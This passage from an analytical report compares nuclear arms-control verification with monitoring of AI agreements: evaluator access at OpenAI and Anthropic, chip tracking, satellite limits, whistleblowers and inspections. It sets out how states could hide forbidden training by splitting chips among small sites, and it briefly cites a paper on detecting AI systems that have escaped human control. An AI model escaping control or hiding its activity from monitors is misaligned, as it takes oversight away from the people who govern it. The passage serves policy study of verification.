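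OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November and named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. The table compares the August investigation with two of the newer arrangements. Their terms are given as reported in NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) and Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

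| Arrangement | Access | Limits | Control over publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI, report in August | Three people for six days, with transcripts, messages and interviews | Seven agreed questions and dates set by OpenAI | OpenAI could remove any non-public information |
| METR at Anthropic, from October | Six people, with roughly the access of Anthropic's own risk assessors | No customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture | No veto, but narrow redactions that METR can question in public |
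| Apollo at OpenAI, from November | Six people for four months, with selected models and training data | OpenAI selects the staff they can speak to and can withhold information for technical, security or commercial reasons | OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, but not because a finding is unfavourable |

Altman had also used the phrase "employee-like access". Von Arx said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that OpenAI's terms fell short of this, partly because no assessor could read its internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards yet existed for such assessments, that it expected to deepen the relationships, and that assessors could ask to speak to other employees. Mowshowitz, who writes an AI newsletter, welcomed the choice of assessors but agreed that the terms did not meet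 Altman's promise. The comparison with Anthropic supports the critics, although Anthropic gives its other evaluators less access than it gives METR, and both companies choose their own evaluators.

The rules on interviews matter because employees can tell an evaluator where to look. If a person whom OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how that limits the findings.

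## What nuclear monitoring does and does not teach about AI agreements

METR and Apollo work inside AI companies by invitation. No treaty limited AI development in late 2026, so outsiders had far fewer rules to check than nuclear analysts did.

### What there is to verify

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and six AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's preferred name for advanced AI). Mascellino (2026) explains in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the accord is voluntary. Each company agreed to monitor its models, have an internal team check the controls, work with an independent outside auditor, and have a board committee ensure that problems get fixed. But Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that there is no common auditor or testing method.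 Two companies could therefore claim to comply after very different audits, which outsiders could compare only if the results were public.

That same month, the United States and China agreed to "exchange views on risks and benefits" of AI and to set up a channel for reporting incidents to each other. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes nearly identical statements from the two governments. In The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he also expected the two countries to share ways of testing models before release. None of these measures limits what AI systems either country may build.

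Trump and Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. They promised more cooperation on AI but announced no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Xi called for coordination on safety, while Trump opposed global rules that might constrain the technology. Bessent said the next day that the two leaders had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). That agreement is closer to a rule, but outsiders have almost no way to check it, because a missile battery looks the same from above whether an officer or a computer program picks the target.

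Binding limits on AI exist only in proposals. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compare eight such proposals, which rely largely on controlling AI chips. One draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would require monitoring of any cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips.

### The role that verification studies give outsiders

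Mauricio Baker's 2023 paper, *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, was an early comparison of the two fields. Baker argued that, with enough preparation, verifying an AI treaty might pose problems no harder than those governments had managed in nuclear arms control. He wanted researchers to develop ways of inspecting chips without exposing secrets, and states to build a partial verification system early so that they could extend it quickly if they later agreed on limits.

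Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe six largely independent layers of verification. Three use hardware: security features in the chips, devices that record data passing between chips, and sensors such as power meters. The other three are whistleblower programs, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Satellite images and open-source analysis are only supplements, because a determined state could evade them. But a government that puts a data centre underground to avoid satellites needs more contractors, any of whom might reveal the site.

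The eight proposals also leave most of the work to states or international bodies. Seven include on-site inspectors, six include satellites, and five include whistleblower protection. Two would monitor where AI researchers work, much like Rotblat's register of scientists. Under the draft treaty, the United States and China would each run their own verification effort and promise not to interfere with the other's satellites, in language borrowed from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty.

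*Signals in the Noise* (2026) gives civil society and individuals a more direct role, but in detecting AI systems that have escaped human control rather than states that break a treaty. Even for that purpose, according to the paper, open sources are insufficient without other kinds of intelligence.

### What outsiders can see and count

Large AI data centres are much easier to see than centrifuge plants. Modern centrifuges use roughly 50 kilowatt-hours of electricity per separative work unit. At that rate, the centrifuge hall that Siegfried Hecker saw at Yongbyon would draw about 46 kilowatts on average. A gigawatt data centre draws about 20,000 times as much and turns nearly all of that power into heat. North Korea's machines were probably less efficient, but not by enough to change the comparison.

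This advantage may not last. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a single analysis for their claim that satellites reliably detect data centres above about 10 megawatts. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) cites estimates that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given level of ability to about a third each year, and that the work chips do per watt grows about 1.6-fold each year. Together, these would cut the electricity needed by a factor of 4.8 a year. If both trends continued, training that takes a gigawatt today would fall to the 10-megawatt threshold in about three years (log 100 ÷ log 4.8 = 2.9).

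Uranium enrichment went through a similar change when centrifuges replaced gaseous diffusion, which used about 50 times as much electricity. But the switch took decades, and a bomb still needs kilograms of material. The largest data centres would remain important if a treaty restricted only the most capable models of the day, because developers with the most compute can use the better algorithms too.

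Fewer companies can make AI chips than can make the equipment for producing bomb material. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all of the most advanced processors, three companies make the fast memory they need, and only ASML in the Netherlands makes the most advanced machines for printing circuits. An analyst of AI chips can therefore learn a lot from a few companies' accounts, whereas William Potter's researchers had to track many sellers.

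Those accounts seldom show where the chips are, however. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to their owners but had identified the data centres for only 15 percent of the total. Epoch estimates that its coverage has since grown to about 45 percent of world capacity. At the time of their report, hundreds of thousands of chips, and possibly millions, had no known owner. A gigawatt site with the same power use per chip as Colossus 2 would need about 465,000 chips.

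For this reason, Scher and Thiergart would focus on tracking chips from the factory rather than searching for secret data centres. Governments would have to do most of this tracking, because outsiders cannot see a manufacturer's delivery records. Even a complete register would not show who was using each chip, since customers can rent computing from another country. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that Washington restricted remote access to certain advanced chips on 16 November.

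Chips also don't retain the kind of physical traces that have been very useful to nuclear inspectors. A swab from a wall can contain uranium particles years after the work ended, but a chip that is now used for other work carries no residue of the model it helped train.

### Rules and access

States with safeguards agreements have to declare their nuclear plants, but no treaty requires a government to declare an AI data centre. Finding a hidden data centre therefore does not by itself show that anyone has broken a rule. Similarly, China's missile silos broke no treaty, so their discovery informed debate about Chinese strategy but gave no international body a violation to judge. Analysts can still compare an AI company's conduct with its own promises or with domestic law.

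AI also has no body like the IAEA that can ask to enter a suspected site. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates inspections of data centres as feasible now, though they take a lot of labour and cannot provide continuous monitoring. The main obstacle is therefore getting governments to agree to them.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) recommends the IAEA as a model and credits it with uncovering Iran's secret enrichment facilities. That overstates the agency's role, since American intelligence had told it where to find Natanz. Baker and colleagues note that the IAEA has often learned of violations from national agencies. An AI inspectorate would probably need outside leads as well, and some could come from independent analysts.

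### Insiders and funders

Insiders who reported on nuclear programs had little protection. Laws in California and the European Union now give AI employees some, but those laws would not cover an engineer in Shenzhen who reported to a foreign inspectorate.

Police can watch who visits an inspectorate's office, a problem that Rotblat left open. Baker and colleagues offer a partial solution in which an AI developer would regularly send many employees to a building secured by the inspectors. The visits would all be the same length, which would make it harder to tell who had reported something. Employees could also check their employer's declarations against what they knew of the work. Like Clark and Sohn, Baker and colleagues suggest rewards and asylum for people who report violations.

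OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google listed 1,254 for its first Gemini models. If each person independently had a half-percent chance of reporting a violation, the chance of at least one report would be about 76 percent for GPT-4 and 99.8 percent for Gemini. For a hand-picked team of 20, it would be less than 10 percent. Baker and colleagues warn that automation could reduce the number of people a developer needs, which would leave fewer people who could report a violation.

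Independent funding is hard to find in both fields. Some of the money for nuclear monitoring comes from governments, and money for AI verification can come from people with a stake in AI companies. Baker and colleagues' study, for example, was funded partly by gifts made or recommended by a group that included Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in Anthropic. RAND, which published the study, says donors have no influence over its findings.

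The group also included Longview and Founders Pledge, which fund nuclear work too, so a change in their priorities could affect both fields. AI verification technology has funding for now, but grants to develop hardware do not pay analysts to watch data centres. Grants for one type of hardware came to $4.1 million in 2024, about as much as foundations probably spend on open-source nuclear monitoring in a year.

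### How much time a warning gives

North Korea took about 13 years to build its light-water reactor at Yongbyon, which gave analysts plenty of time to study it. A gigawatt data centre also takes many months to build, so satellite images can give early warning of new capacity. But once the chips are running, a developer could train a forbidden model within weeks or months.

The IAEA's procedures are far too slow for that. The Turquzabad case took almost eight years to reach the Security Council, long enough for more than 30 consecutive 90-day training runs. People can also copy a finished model's files and move them before inspectors arrive.

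An AI agreement would therefore need a way to act before a violation was proved. Baker and colleagues describe a series of responses to ambiguous evidence, from a request for clarification to a closer investigation. In an extreme case, inspectors could demand that a state switch off some or all of its AI computing while they investigated. This could be very expensive, so few governments would accept it on the basis of an outsider's photograph.

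### Two test violations

Suppose a treaty banned secret AI data centres and any training run above 10²⁶ operations. One country builds a secret gigawatt data centre, and another does a banned training run in a declared data centre. The table shows what each kind of monitoring might find today.

| Method | Secret gigawatt data centre | Forbidden training in a declared data centre |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | Probably the building and its cooling, but not necessarily its purpose | Nothing |
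| Chip sales and company accounts | Possibly a large number of missing chips | Nothing, because the chips are where they should be |
| Searches of public material | Possibly permits, job advertisements or contractors' posts | Nothing, unless the model leaves traces online |
| Employees | Reports from builders, suppliers, technicians or researchers | Reports from researchers, managers or people who run the computers |
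| Evaluators invited by a company | Little, unless employees tell them about it | Possibly the training, if it falls within their access |
| Treaty inspectors | The site, once a lead tells them where to look | The training, if they can account for nearly all the computing |

The secret data centre would give off about 13 times as much heat as Yongbyon's light-water reactor sends into the river. A tunnel could hide the chips, but their heat would still have to leave the tunnel, so the government might do better to disguise the site as an ordinary data centre.

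A state could also divide the chips among smaller sites. Scher and Thiergart estimate that 5,000 H100s need about 6 megawatts, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes. A gigawatt would supply about 167 sites of that size, each below the 10 megawatts at which satellites are supposed to be reliable. In their example, splitting the work among 20 sites adds 30 percent to its cost, which they think a state could easily afford. Satellite images would then be much less useful. But each site would need technicians and guards, so more people would know something about the project. Baker and colleagues expect whistleblower programs to remain effective for this reason, although many workers might not know what the chips were doing.

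*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) considers a more extreme arrangement, in which each site has at most 16 H100s and the sites are linked by ordinary consumer internet connections. It examines whether a developer could train a model like Llama 3.1-405B, a large model Meta released in 2024, in two years or less. Training that model took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations. About 1,500 H100s running at 40 percent of peak speed could do that many in two years, which would require 94 sites. Slow connections would raise the number of sites, but a room with 16 chips would be practically impossible to identify from orbit.

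*The Closing Window* (2026) lists several ways governments could respond. They could limit the memory in unmonitored clusters, lower the permitted size of those clusters, ask internet providers to look for suspicious data transfers, or have intelligence agencies search for the sites. Outsiders could do little of this work. In *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) also expect such training to be harder to detect and shut down, though they think export controls on chips would still help.

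Forbidden training inside a declared data centre is difficult to detect even at today's scale. Colossus 2 would need roughly 42 hours to perform 10²⁶ operations, which is only 1.9 percent of a 90-day period. To rule out one such run, inspectors comparing the site's total computing with its declared jobs would have to account for more than 98 percent of that total. If better algorithms cut the compute needed to a third, the run would take up 0.65 percent of the period. Splitting this smaller run among ten similar sites would take up less than 0.1 percent at each.

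Nuclear inspectors face the same kind of problem at reprocessing plants. A large plant can separate 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year, so a measurement error of 1 percent amounts to 80 kilograms, which the IAEA counts as enough for ten bombs. Inspectors add cameras, seals and frequent visits because measurements alone are not precise enough. For AI, Baker and colleagues propose adding checks built into the chips, but warn that these still have serious security problems. Until such checks work, outsiders would depend mainly on employees to learn about forbidden training.

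### Starting before there is a treaty

Outsiders can begin monitoring AI before governments agree on limits, as NRDC did for nuclear testing with its seismic stations in the Soviet Union. Governments later adopted two of those stations. AI analysts have a particular reason to start early, because the chips that companies have already sold become harder to account for as the stock grows and records disappear. If a future treaty tracked every new chip, inspectors would need to search for hidden ones only once, when it took effect, but they would have to account for every chip sold before then.

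Early work can also test methods. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes trying out chip-export verification methods that could later support broader agreements. Scher and Thiergart argue that good verification methods could make governments more willing to negotiate. NRDC's experience only partly supports this, because Mikhail Gorbachev already wanted a test ban.

The case against relying on outsiders is that their findings have no effect unless an inspectorate can follow them up. Analysts have watched Yongbyon for years while no inspectors were there, and North Korea has kept expanding it. If a researcher found a secret Chinese AI data centre in 2027, no international board would have authority to investigate. The channel for reporting AI incidents connects the two governments, so the researcher would first have to persuade one of them to use it.

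Such a finding could also intensify the rivalry. American officials, some of whom welcomed the discovery of China's silos, might cite the data centre to justify tighter export controls or faster construction at home. Chinese officials could use Epoch's pictures of American data centres in the same way.

Accurate information can sometimes calm such fears. In 1961 satellite photographs showed that the Soviet Union had far fewer long-range missiles than many Americans believed. Epoch's low estimate for Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia could likewise correct an exaggerated view of China's progress. But correcting the missile estimate did not end the arms race, and the United States went on to deploy 1,000 Minuteman missiles.

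The lack of an inspectorate is a bigger problem for accusing governments of violations than for listing chips and data centres. Someone with authority has to judge whether a government broke a treaty, but a public list is useful without a ruling. Negotiators could use it to check each other's first declarations. The list would also be less likely to inflame rivalry if analysts covered American and Chinese sites equally well, which they did not in 2026.
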